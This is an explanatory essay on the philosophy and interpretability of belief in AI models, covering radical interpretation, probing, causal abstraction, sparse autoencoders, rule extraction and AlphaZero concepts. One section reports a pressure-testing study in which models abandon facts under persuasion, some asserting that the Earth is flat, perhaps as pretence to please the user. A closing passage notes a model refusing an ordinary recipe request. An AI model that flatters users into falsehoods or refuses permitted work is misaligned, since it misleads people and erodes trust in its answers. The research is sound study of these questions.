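In *Radical Interpretation* (1973), Donald Davidson imagined an interpreter who has no dictionary and knows nothing about what a speaker believes. The speaker says "Es regnet". To work out what the words mean, the interpreter needs to know that the speaker thinks it is raining, but the best evidence of what the speaker thinks is what he says. Davidson's solution was a principle of charity, by which the interpreter assumes that speakers are mostly right and consistent. If people nearly always say "Es regnet"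 when it is raining nearby, the words probably mean that it is raining, and the interpreter can treat the exceptions as mistakes.

Lewis's puzzle about Karl was a reply to Davidson. Chalmers points out that Davidson in effect starts from facts about behaviour, while Lewis also allows facts about internal mechanisms.

Beliefs are also hard to separate from desires, because different combinations of the two can explain the same action. A doctor who orders a kidney test may think the disease is likely, or may think it unlikely but dread missing it.

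W. V. O. Quine argued in 1960 that some of these choices have no right answer. In his example, a translator hears "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The word could mean "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part", since anyone who points at one points at the other, and the translator can preserve either reading by adjusting the translations of other words. *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, a 2026 conference abstract, applies the argument to Chalmers's thought log. If several incompatible sets of attitudes fit a system equally well, the entries in the log depend partly on the interpreter's earlier choices. The abstract concludes that anyone who wants a unique log must either find much stricter constraints or give up the view of belief that leads to the problem.

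### Three views of what it takes to believe something

According to *AI Wellbeing* (2025), interpretivists such as Davidson and Daniel Dennett hold that having beliefs and desires consists in behaving in ways that make sense as rational given those beliefs and desires. On this view, there is no further fact about whether the system really has them. For an interpretivist, whether a language model has beliefs depends on whether attributing beliefs to it predicts what it does, not on how the network produces the behaviour.

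Representationalists think that a belief is an internal state that represents the world as being a certain way and helps to produce action. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, collect five conditions that philosophers have placed on representation, and argue that language models meet all of them:

- Their internal states carry information about the world.
- Those states affect what the model does.
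- Reasoning with them follows patterns familiar from everyday psychology.
- Their structure mirrors the structure of what they represent, as with relations between colours.
- They came about through selection, with training in the role of evolution.

Goldstein and Levinstein's main case study is the Othello-playing model. They are more cautious about beliefs, which also require stable dispositions to act. Models' behaviour in games suggests such dispositions, but Goldstein and Levinstein do not consider the evidence decisive.

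Other researchers deny that language models have beliefs at all. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning, which relates that form to something outside language. In their thought experiment, two people on separate islands exchange messages through an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable, learns which replies usually follow which messages, and eventually impersonates one of them. It manages small talk well. But when a bear chases the other islander and she asks how to defend herself with some sticks, the octopus, which has never encountered a bear or a stick, cannot help.

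In *Talking about Large Language Models*, Murray Shanahan argues that someone who asks a bare language model who first walked on the Moon is really asking which words are likely to come next, given the distribution of words in human text. He accepts "the model believes" as convenient shorthand, but thinks a system can have beliefs in the full sense only if it can tell truth from falsehood by checking its claims against the world.

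Goldstein and Levinstein reply that training a network to predict words does not settle what it represents in order to predict them. The Othello model, for example, came to encode the board. This is a good reply to anyone who infers from the training objective alone that a model represents only words. It is less effective against Shanahan, whose objection is about what a model does with its representations. Current models can also give sensible advice about sticks and bears, though they have read far more about both than the octopus had.

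### One number for sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, studied the interpretivist's question experimentally. If a model has a degree of belief in some proposition, one number should predict its answers to many different questions that depend on that proposition.

They used 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, the model read a patient's profile, and the proposition was that the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read part of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to identify hidden enemies, and the proposition was that a certain player was a werewolf. In the third, it read about a social science experiment, and the proposition was that one condition would produce a higher average result than the other.

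For every case, each of nine models answered 16 prompts:

- One asked for the probability of the proposition as a number.
- Two asked how likely it was on a five-point scale.
- One asked for a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient.
- Twelve asked for a decision on stated terms. Four gave a probability above which to say yes, four offered a bet, and four stated how much worse one kind of error was than the other.

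Smolin and Wilder matched the terms in the last group. A bet that wins r points if the proposition is true and loses one point otherwise is worth taking when

p × r > 1 − p, which is the same as p > 1/(r + 1)

With r = 9, the bet is worth taking if the probability is above 10%. The same threshold applies to testing if missing a case is nine times as bad as testing unnecessarily. Someone who has a definite degree of belief and wants only to maximise the expected score should therefore answer matching prompts the same way.

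The statistical model gives each case a hidden number z between 0 and 1. The probability P that the language model says yes to prompt j is then

log(P / (1 − P)) = αⱼ + βⱼ log(z / (1 − z)), with βⱼ > 0

Each prompt has its own αⱼ and βⱼ, which stay the same for every patient, and each patient has a single z that applies to every prompt. A higher z can never make a yes less likely. Smolin and Wilder set the scale of z by requiring it to equal the average probability that the model would report for that patient. They fitted the prompt values on some patients, then inferred z for new patients from the model's three likelihood judgements and used it to predict the model's 13 decisions. They also predicted the judgements from the decisions.

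Scores broadly rose with general capability. For the most capable models, the predictions put 80% to 95% of pairs of cases in the right order and accounted for 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. Weaker models scored much lower. Their answers tended to change in the right direction as z rose, but the relationship was weak and noisy.

Smolin and Wilder also fitted the prompt values on two domains and two ways of stating the terms, then tested them on the third of each. For the strongest models, the predictions still accounted for roughly 60% to 80% of the variation. Giving each case two hidden numbers instead of one brought no detectable improvement. For the best models, the single stated probability recovered over 90% of the predictive performance. Weaker models often required a higher probability when a decision was presented as a bet, which could be a framing effect or something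 like risk aversion.

These results are good evidence that a strong model's answers about a patient depend on something that works like a degree of belief. They are weaker evidence about what the belief is a belief in. Smolin and Wilder chose the proposition and wrote it into the prompts, and z then ranks the patients. Any proposition that ranks them in the same order would fit equally well, for instance:

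- This patient has chronic kidney disease.
- A doctor who read this profile would suspect chronic kidney disease.
- This profile resembles the profiles of people with the disease.

The bets pay out only if the patient has the disease, so a model that understands them should base its choices on the first proposition. But this assumes that the model means what people mean by "has chronic kidney disease", and working out what it means is half of the interpreter's task in Davidson's problem.

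The scale of z depends on a similar assumption. Doubling log(z / (1 − z)) for every patient and halving every βⱼ would leave all the predicted decisions unchanged. The only reason to prefer one scale over the other is that it matches the model's stated probabilities, taken at face value. Smolin and Wilder claim that belief is a useful abstraction for predicting what capable models do, but they allow that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that the models believe anything.

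It is also unclear whether the probability a model gives describes the model's belief or only the result of one piece of reasoning. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 each reason about the same case five separate times, and asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in a model's answers for a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. The question of what DeepSeek thinks about a patient may therefore have several answers, one for each line of reasoning it might follow.

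### Beliefs under pressure

Smolin and Wilder asked about uncertain matters, and nobody argued with the answers. People are expected to hold on to some beliefs, such as that two and two make four, even when they cannot refute a sceptic's argument against them.

In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) tested whether language models do the same. They used five propositions: the Earth is round, the Moon landings happened, evolution is true, 2 + 2 = 4, and Madrid is the capital of Spain. After a model had rejected the corresponding falsehood, the user followed a script of 20 challenges, none of which offered evidence about the proposition itself. In these challenges, the user appealed to friendship and trust, argued that a language model cannot really know anything, or used the model's earlier concessions against it. The researchers ran each conversation five times,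 with eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors from February 2026. They counted a model as giving way if it endorsed the falsehood or suspended judgement in at least one run.

By this measure, every model gave way at least once. The 2025 models usually did so within three to eight turns. One DeepSeek model said the Earth is flat after the user asked it to be vulnerable and take a risk. The 2026 models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, resisted appeals to friendship better. But they still conceded general points, such as that their confidence only reflects patterns in training data, and then extended the concession to the particular fact. Models that gave way could have admitted that they had no answer to the argument and still kept the belief, but none did.

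The measure is strict on the models, because one lapse in five runs counts and suspending judgement counts as much as reversing it. Sokol and colleagues also did not test people with the same script. A larger difficulty is that "The Earth is flat", said to a user who has pleaded for trust, can be read in at least two ways. The model may have changed its mind, or it may still think what it did before and be trying to please the user. Sokol and colleagues excluded openly hypothetical answers, but they acknowledge that they cannot exclude unannounced pretence. GPT-4o went on to describe how ships and sunsets would look on a flat Earth, which it might do whether it had changed its mind or was pretending.

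Evidence from inside a model could help answer this question. In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3 70B and Gemma-3 27B factual questions along with a false answer, attributed to an encyclopaedia in some prompts and to an anonymous Reddit post in others. While the models reasoned in writing, the researchers decoded their activations into text and counted how often the true and false answers appeared. The balance shifted with the source and with instructions about whom to trust, and it predicted the final answer. By amplifying one of the two answers, the researchers could steer the final answer in 66.7% to 85.4% of cases.

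They call the competing states beliefs, but their method detects the concepts "Paris" and "New York". "New York" could dominate because the model now accepts that New York is the capital of France, or because it has decided to give the answer the user wants. The effect of instructions makes the second explanation quite plausible, since an order to treat the user as the authority is a reason to say "New York" but hardly evidence about France.

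### Many explanations of one network

When behaviour fits two accounts, Lewis's interpreter can appeal to the mechanism to decide between them. This is less helpful if many descriptions of the mechanism also fit. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested how many descriptions fit in networks small enough to search thoroughly.

One network had two inputs and two hidden layers of three units each. Its task was to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one input is 1. A system could do this in many ways, such as by checking for "A or B, but not both" or for "A without B, or B without A".

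Méloux and colleagues first looked for parts of the network that could perform the whole task alone, and found 85. They then tried to interpret each unit in those parts as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, in a way consistent with its activations. Each part allowed about 536 interpretations on average, for a total of over 45,000. Next they worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for places in the network where changing an internal state affected the output exactly as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 such places, with matches for both algorithms.

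As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of interpretations found by the first method rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but the reduction levelled off after four tasks.

Some of this variety is harmless. Méloux and colleagues tested each part with the rest of the network removed, which shows that the part could do the job alone. Several parts may be doing it at once. But redundancy does not explain why a single part has hundreds of conflicting interpretations. XOR has only four possible input combinations, so it constrains an explanation much less than ordinary language does. Méloux and colleagues accept that large models may behave differently, but they think someone needs to show why the problem would disappear.

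Interventions are supposed to rule out bad explanations. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) presents a theory of how to match a network to an algorithm without telling "just-so" stories unrelated to its internal workings. Suppose a model reads "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" and should continue with "Juana". One hypothesis is that the model works out whether the giver was named first or second, and then produces the other name. To test this, researchers do the following:

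1. Run the model on another sentence, in which the giver was named first.
2. Take the part of the activation that supposedly records the giver's position.
3. Copy it into the run on the original sentence.
4. Check whether the answer changes to "Kristi", as the hypothesis predicts.

The second step requires a map from the model's activations to the quantities in the algorithm. Researchers usually use only linear maps, which amount to choosing directions in activation space. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if any reversible map is allowed, any algorithm that solves a task will match any network that solves it. The proof needs a few assumptions, mainly that no layer loses information about the input and that every possible output can be produced from each layer.

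In their experiments, flexible maps worked even where the network could not do the task. They perfectly matched language models with random weights, which had learned nothing, to the algorithm about names. A model with 410 million weights began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but a sufficiently flexible map matched it to the algorithm almost perfectly at every stage. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only once the model was fully trained.

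The flexible map can succeed because it performs much of the algorithm's computation itself. Codes have the same problem. An interpreter who may decode each letter of a string by a different rule can turn that string into any message of the same length.

Sutter and colleagues therefore see a dilemma. Some evidence suggests that networks encode certain things non-linearly, so allowing only linear maps may miss part of what a model represents. Relaxing the restriction makes the test easier to pass, and there is no principled point at which to stop. Their theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn the right map from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. In the experiments, the maps did work on new sentences, but these were of the same kind as the sentences used to fit the maps.

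Restricting the maps to linear ones doesn't guarantee a unique answer either. Sparse autoencoders, which break activations into a dictionary of directions, are linear in this sense. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of them on the same model, with the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They matched the features of the two dictionaries as closely as possible and counted a feature as shared if its partner pointed in nearly the same direction.

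Two dictionaries trained on a small model shared 42% of their roughly 33,000 features, and two trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30% of their 131,000. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine dictionaries on the small model, about 35% of the features in a typical one appeared in none of the others. At least some of the unshared features were meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its closest match in the other dictionary responded to something unrelated.

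The overlap depends on the method. It rose with longer training and with an older type of autoencoder, and fell with larger dictionaries. Earlier studies with smaller dictionaries had found over 90% agreement. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations but should not be treated as a list of the features the model really uses. Two researchers who logged the same model with two such dictionaries could therefore write quite different logs, and both could be accurate but incomplete.

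### Are people any different?

Davidson thought that some of this variety was no more worrying than the difference between Celsius and Fahrenheit, which give different numbers for the same temperature. Two feature dictionaries may likewise capture the same information in different units. But nobody has an exact formula for converting one dictionary into the other, as there is for Celsius and Fahrenheit.

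Méloux and colleagues discuss a more pragmatic reply, that an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict and control a system. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics, Lagrangian and Hamiltonian, that describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. This standard is sensible for someone who wants to stop a model from answering in Russian, but less satisfying for someone who wants to know whether a model lied. A false statement is a lie only if the speaker believed otherwise, and two accounts that predict the same words can disagree about what the model believed.

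Another option is to add constraints. Méloux and colleagues found that preferring the simplest explanation did not single out one explanation of their networks. They suggest requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out and to pass several kinds of test. Herrmann and Levinstein's four standards for belief also act as constraints, since an accurate representation may still fail on coherence or use. Lewis proposed that some properties are more natural than others and so better candidates for what a thought is about, which would favour "rabbit" over "undetached rabbit part".

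Quine's argument was about human speakers, so if he was right, people's beliefs are underdetermined too. If belief required a unique interpretation, it might turn out that nobody believes anything, which is a good reason to reject the requirement.

Two accounts can both fit the evidence so far without both fitting all possible evidence. Clever Hans, a horse famous in Germany in the early 1900s, tapped out the answers to sums with his hoof. He could have been doing arithmetic or responding to slight movements by the people around him. Both accounts fitted his performances until a psychologist had him questioned by people who didn't know the answers, and Hans could no longer give them. Most disputes about language models also seem to be ones that further evidence could settle. Whether a model has changed its belief about the Earth or is only being agreeable should affect its behavior somewhere,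 for example in its answers to a second user who has not asked for its trust.

People are easier to interpret than models in one respect. Grzankowski (2024), in *Real sparks of artificial intelligence and the importance of inner interpretability*, points out that when a child passes a psychological test, we have independent evidence that the child's brain works much like an adult's. Even a crow's brain has important similarities to ours. The natural interpretation of a child is therefore a good first guess. A language model that passes the same test is built very differently and was trained on much of the internet, so Grzankowski thinks researchers need to look at how it produces its answers. Interpreters need a separate argument for applying to a model the constraints they can more or less take for granted with a child.

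### Content that depends on the surroundings

Even a complete description of a network might not settle what its states are about. Externalists hold that the content of a thought depends partly on the thinker's environment or history. In Hilary Putnam's 1975 example, a distant planet is just like Earth except that the clear liquid in its lakes and taps is not H₂O. Someone there could match someone on Earth in every relevant internal respect and still mean a different substance by "water".

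Several of the theories that Goldstein and Levinstein survey are externalist, meaning that what a state represents depends partly on things outside the system. On informational theories, a state represents what it carries information about, as smoke carries information about fire. On teleosemantic theories, it represents whatever it was selected to respond to. Externalism also suggests a reply to the octopus argument about language models. Most people who use the name "Aristotle" have never met him, and refer to him through a chain of other speakers. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen have argued that a model's words might refer in the same way, because the model learned them from people whose words refer.

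Externalism could settle what the lesion classifier's label means when its weights alone do not. Two classifiers could have identical weights even though one learned from laboratory examinations of the tissue and the other from doctors' opinions, if the doctors agreed with the laboratory on every training photograph. On a teleosemantic theory, the first classifier's label plausibly means that the lesion is malignant, and the second's that doctors would call it malignant. The records of how engineers collected the training labels would reveal this difference, but no probe or intervention on the classifiers could.

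The history of a language model is less tidy. The model is first trained on an enormous collection of text, some of it true, and then usually trained further with rewards for answers that people rate highly. In that further training, true answers and highly rated answers often coincide, as the doctors and the laboratory did, so we may not be able to tell from this history which of the two the model learned to give.

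## Can everything a network has learned be stated in human terms?

Although the meaning of the lesion classifier's label may depend on how engineers trained the classifier, the label it gives a photograph depends only on the photograph and the weights. In principle, someone could completely describe how the classifier assigns labels in propositional logic, which builds complex statements out of simple ones with "and", "or" and "not".

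### One unit as a formula

Suppose a lender uses a single unit to decide on loans. It has three inputs, each 0 or 1: a is 1 if the applicant has a job, b if they have savings, and c if they own a house. The unit approves the loan when 2a + b + c is at least 3. There are eight possible applicants:

| a (job) | b (savings) | c (house) | 2a + b + c | Approved? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
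| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | no |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | no |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | no |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | no |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | yes |

The unit outputs yes exactly when "a and (b or c)" is true, so it approves people who have a job and either savings or a house. Other weights, such as 5, 3 and 3 with a threshold of 8, give the same formula.

The outputs of such units can be inputs to other units, so a whole network of them also has a formula. Ordinary networks use longer numbers than 0 and 1, but a computer stores those numbers as binary digits and calculates with logic gates, so these networks have formulas too.

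However, the table doubles in size with every added input. Ten inputs need 1,024 rows, and thirty need over a billion. A black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 inputs, so the number of rows in its table has 237 digits. A formula can be much shorter than its table, as the loan example shows, and a circuit that imitates the network's arithmetic gate by gate grows only in proportion to the network's size. But such a circuit replaces billions of weights with even more gates, which are no easier to read.

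### Approximate rules and exact circuits

Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik accepted an approximate description of a network in order to get a shorter one. In *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (1996), they presented a program that turns a network into a decision tree, a branching series of questions that ends in a label. The program learns the tree from the network's labels instead of the correct ones. When too few examples reach a branch, it generates more and uses the network to label them. On four test problems, the trees agreed with the networks on most new cases and predicted better than trees that other programs learned directly from the data.

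Agreement on most cases doesn't show that the tree and the network use the same evidence. If doctors usually lay rulers beside lesions with irregular borders, a tree that classifies lesions by their borders could closely match a network that responds to rulers.

Adnan Darwiche and colleagues avoid this problem by compiling the network, which means converting it into a Boolean circuit that gives the same output for every possible input. They then convert the circuit into a special form that makes certain questions quick to answer, such as how many pixels of an image would have to change before the label did. In 2020, they used this method on two networks that classified small images of handwritten digits. Both were very accurate, but it took far more pixel changes to alter one network's labels than the other's, a difference nobody could have inferred from their accuracy. The special form can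 be exponentially larger than the network, however, so the method works only for small networks.

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, studied how hard it is in general to answer such questions. Take the applicant who has a job and savings but no house:

- **Fewest changes.** How many of the applicant's answers would have to change to reverse the decision? One, since losing either the job or the savings would be enough.
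- **Smallest sufficient reason.** What is the smallest set of facts that guarantees approval, whatever the others are? Having a job and having savings.
- **Counting.** If the lender knows only that the applicant has a job, how many ways of filling in the rest lead to approval? Three out of four.

For a given question, Barceló and colleagues call one class of models more interpretable than another if answering the question about its models belongs to an easier class of computational problems. In the table below, "easy" means that the time to answer grows at a manageable rate with the size of the model. "Hard" means that no known method avoids explosive growth in that time in the worst case.

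| Question | Decision tree | Single unit | Network with several layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest changes | easy | easy | hard |
| Smallest sufficient reason | hard | easy | harder still |
| Counting | easy | hard | hard |

This partly supports the common opinion that trees and single units are more interpretable than deep networks, but neither of the simpler models is better for every question. The measure is also based on a computer's time rather than a reader's, so a decision tree with a million branches counts as easy for two of the three questions even though no person could understand it.

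A network can therefore have a complete specification that no one can read, though a computer may be able to answer questions about it. The vocabulary is another obstacle, because a formula for the lesion classifier would refer to the brightness of individual pixels in the photograph and would not contain the words "border" and "ruler".

### Programs that learn rules from the start

Another option is to build systems whose knowledge is in readable form to begin with. Evans, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Apperception Engine*, tested a program that takes a sequence of sensor readings and searches for a set of rules that would produce it. A typical rule is

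on(X) ⇒ off(X)

which means that anything that is on now will be off at the next step. The program can also introduce objects and properties that no sensor reports, if they help to explain the readings. It did better than neural networks on several kinds of puzzle, including nursery tunes and objects that pass out of sight behind others, and it matched human performance on intelligence-test questions about continuing a sequence.

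The sequences contained fewer than 300 bits of information, however, while even a small colour photograph contains over a million. Somebody also has to turn the raw readings into statements like "sensor a is on" before the program starts, and for the letter sequences the researchers gave it the order of the alphabet. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that learned programs become less readable when they are large and contain many invented terms. They still expect such a program to be easier to understand than a large array of numbers, and they are probably right, but readers can't understand an invented term until someone works out what it refers to.

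Physicists often want an equation instead of a set of rules. In symbolic regression, a program searches through formulas built from variables, constants and operations such as addition and division for one that fits the data without being too long. Hooker and Hooker (2017), in *Machine Learning and the Future of Realism*, doubted that a learning machine would give people anything like this. They imagined Newton applying one to the movements of the planets. They thought he would probably find hundreds of printed pages of numerical relationships in its internal states instead of the inverse square law, and that only the machine could use this representation of gravity.

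Five years later, Pablo Lemos and colleagues tried something very similar in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*. They trained a neural network on 30 years of data on the motion of the Sun, planets and large moons, then used symbolic regression to find a formula for the force the network had learned. The formula was equivalent to Newton's law of gravitation, and the method also inferred the masses of the bodies.

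This is an impressive counterexample, but Lemos and colleagues helped the network considerably by building in Newton's second and third laws of motion and the assumption that the laws of physics are the same in every place and direction. As a result, one component of the network had to represent a force. They also knew that a short formula existed, whereas nobody knows whether there is one for what makes a lesion look malignant.

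A short formula may also tell people little. In *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026) distinguish understanding a model's structure from connecting the model to what scientists already know about the subject, and hold that a scientific discovery requires both. Newton's law of gravitation has the same simple structure whatever the value of the gravitational constant, but a physicist who found a formula of that form in unfamiliar data would still need to work out what its symbols measured. Gambhir and colleagues also maintain that machine learning models differ from classical scientific models only in size.

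Hooker and Hooker raise a problem for any such standard. Suppose a Martian were comfortable with the hundreds of pages about gravity. It seems arbitrary to say the Martian has no interpretable model just because humans can't follow it. "Readable" then means readable by a particular reader, and the limits of what can be stated in human terms would depend partly on humans.

### When the parts stand for nothing

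A network differs from Newton's theory in more than size. Each symbol in Newton's equations stands for something, such as a mass or a distance. In *Scientific Inference with Interpretable Machine Learning* (2022), Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues argue that the parts of a neural network generally don't stand for anything in the world.

Their example is an imaginary researcher, Laura, who has real data on students in Portuguese schools and wants to know how language skills are related to mathematical skills. Grades run from 0 to 20. She begins with a simple model:

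predicted maths grade = 10.46 + 0.77 × (Portuguese grade − average Portuguese grade)

The number 10.46 is the predicted maths grade for a student with an average Portuguese grade, and 0.77 is how much the prediction rises with each additional point in Portuguese.

Laura then trains a three-layer network that also uses the students' other recorded attributes, such as age and parents' education. On students outside the training data, the average squared error falls from 16.0 to 8.9, so a typical error falls from about four points to three. Some of this improvement may come from the additional attributes rather than the network itself. But the weights can no longer be interpreted individually, because increasing one may raise a predicted grade, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on all the others.

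A network's parts may stand for something that researchers could find by looking harder. Freiesleben and colleagues think this is hopeless for single units, and they cite one unit in an image network that responds to cats' heads, car bodies and bees. They wrote before most of the work on sparse autoencoders, which have revealed more recognisable features, although different autoencoders produce different ones.

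Freiesleben and colleagues propose treating the model as representing the world only as a whole. Laura can still draw conclusions about students from it, as follows:

1. She puts her question precisely: what is the expected maths grade of students with a given Portuguese grade?
2. She checks that a perfect predictor, together with facts about how the attributes are distributed, would be enough to answer it.
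3. She averages the network's predictions over the students who have that Portuguese grade:

   estimate for grade i = (sum of predictions for students with grade i) / (number of those students)

4. She estimates how much the result would vary with different data and with a different trained network.

Because grades are a noisy measure of skill, Laura also adds copies of the data with each Portuguese grade shifted by up to three points. She finds that maths grades rise clearly with Portuguese grades between 8 and 17. Outside that range, there are too few students to say much. This finding is a proposition about students that can be true or false, but no weight or unit in the network represents it. It describes only which grades go together, not whether teaching a student more Portuguese would improve their maths. Her margins of error depend on the assumption that the training procedure gets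 the relationship right on average, which she can't test.

Laura could have answered this question without a network by averaging the students' actual maths grades. The method is more useful for questions about combinations of attributes that few students share. But like someone using a truth probe, she has to put her question into words before the network can help, so she can't ask about a pattern she has no concept of.

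### Chess concepts that people didn't have

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and plays far better than any human. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found that many of the network's internal representations correspond to human chess concepts, although it had never seen a human game. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) looked for concepts that human players lack.

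AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring possible continuations of the game. For a given position, the researchers compared the activations along its preferred continuation with those along clearly worse ones. They looked for a direction v that satisfied

v · h⁺ₜ ≥ v · h⁻ₜ for every step t

where h⁺ₜ is the activation at step t of the preferred continuation and h⁻ₜ the activation at the same step of a worse one. Among the directions that met this condition, they took the one with the smallest sum of absolute values, which tends to set most of its numbers to zero. For plans that work by preventing something, they reversed the inequality.

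This produced many candidate concepts, and two tests then removed most of them. The first test kept a concept only if a weaker, earlier version of AlphaZero could learn it from example positions and apply it to new ones. It eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. The second test kept a concept only if activations from AlphaZero's own games could reproduce its direction more accurately than activations from human games could. It eliminated 27.1% of the rest.

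In one of the resulting positions, White's queen and rooks are aimed at a weakened black king, and most players would continue the attack by capturing on h5 with a rook. AlphaZero instead moves the queen to c1 to regroup on the other side of the board. Schut and colleagues describe the concept as roughly "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board", but they warn that these concepts are difficult to label without oversimplifying them.

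They therefore taught the concepts by example. Their pupils were four leading grandmasters: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each of them first tried to find the best move in a set of positions, then studied AlphaZero's analysis of the same positions, and finally tried new positions that illustrated the same concepts. An earlier version of the work, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), gives the results without saying which player was which:

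| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Positions in each test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 12 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 12 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 12 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 16 |

All four grandmasters improved, but the tests were short, and the fourth got only one more position right. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The researchers don't report a comparison group of grandmasters who studied ordinary AlphaZero positions, so some of the improvement may come from getting used to its style, or from easier positions in the second test. One player found AlphaZero's move for one concept before the teaching but missed it in a later position. But the players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments on the final test and then chose a different one, so the scores may understate what they learned.

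It is also debatable how alien the concepts are. The grandmasters could explain many of the moves in ordinary chess terms once they had seen the analysis. One called a bishop move clever because it provoked a pawn advance that White could later exploit. Schut and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero often combines familiar ideas but weights them differently. For example, it gives less weight than human players do to the number and value of its pieces, and more to space and activity. If that is right, people can describe each plan but have no short rule for knowing when to prefer it. The grandmasters seem to have picked up some of that knowledge from examples, without anyone stating it.

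### Patterns that people can't see

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a network misclassifies it. For example, the network may label an altered photograph of a dog as a cat, even though it still looks like a dog to a person. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Andrew Ilyas and colleagues argued that the network may be responding to real patterns in the data rather than simply making a mistake.

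Researchers altered every image in a training set so that an existing network would misclassify it, then gave each image the wrong label that the network now assigned. To a person, the labels looked wrong, with dogs labelled as cats and ships as frogs. The researchers trained a new network on this set and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. Its accuracy was 44% or 63%, depending on how they had chosen the wrong labels, compared with 95% after normal training and 10% for guessing among the ten categories.

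The new network had seen hardly any images labelled "cat" that a person would recognise as cats. It must have learned from the alterations, which means they contained patterns that also occur in ordinary photographs of cats. Ilyas and colleagues concluded that networks rely on features that do predict the label, although people can't perceive them.

Preetum Nakkiran replied by constructing alterations that fooled a network but taught a new one nothing useful, so some adversarial examples are apparently just bugs.

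Cameron Buckner argues in *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning* (2020) that a pattern can be predictive and still be a by-product of how a system processes its input. Lens flare, for instance, reliably indicates a bright light near the edge of a photograph, but it is an effect of the camera rather than a property of the scene. Buckner thinks we need a better theory of such artefacts before we can say whether the features that networks detect are suitable objects for science.

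The experiment by Ilyas and colleagues can't settle whether a feature the network learned is a fact about cats or only about the photographs, because the training and test photographs came from the same collection. In the same way, a ruler predicts malignancy in every photograph from a clinic where doctors use rulers. A feature that also worked on photographs taken with different cameras, by different people, for different purposes would be much more likely to be a fact about cats. Even then, someone might be able to specify it mathematically without being able to see it or think of it as a feature of cats.

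### New words for machine concepts

If networks use concepts that people have no words for, one response is to coin new words. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) propose this as a general strategy in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*. They assume that humans and machines divide up the world differently, even where the two seem to agree. For example, a unit that responds to positive and negative reviews may not track what a person means by "sentiment", and a new name would remind researchers of that.

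Hewitt and colleagues consider the objection that existing words are sufficient, because people can describe anything new with a long enough combination of old words. They accept that this may be possible, but point out that talking about houses would be awkward if every mention required a description. Single words also combine easily with others, as in "houseboat". They also consider the objection that larger models will come to share our concepts, and reply that adversarial examples will probably persist and that systems which outperform people are likely to move further away from human concepts.

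Their method adds a new word to a language model's vocabulary. The model stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for every word. The researchers put the new word into requests and paired each request with a preferred response and a rejected one. They then adjusted the new word's embedding until the preferred responses became more likely. They left all the other weights unchanged, so the model behaved exactly as before on requests without the word.

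Two of the experiments taught human concepts to Gemma, an openly available model from Google. A new word for "ensure" made it much more likely to write responses of the requested length. A new word for variety substantially increased its chance of finding the right number in a game where it had to guess a number from 1 to 9. Without the word, Gemma nearly always guessed 5 or 7, and had only about a 20% chance of finding the right number within 100 guesses.

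A third experiment went in the other direction. Hewitt and colleagues had Gemma rate its own responses, then trained a word for whatever distinguished its highest-rated responses from its lowest-rated ones. When asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely good in this sense, Gemma wrote an effusive one. When asked for one that was extremely *not* good, it refused to give a recipe, and refusals were often the responses it rated lowest. The average ratings were 3.8 and 3.2 out of 5.

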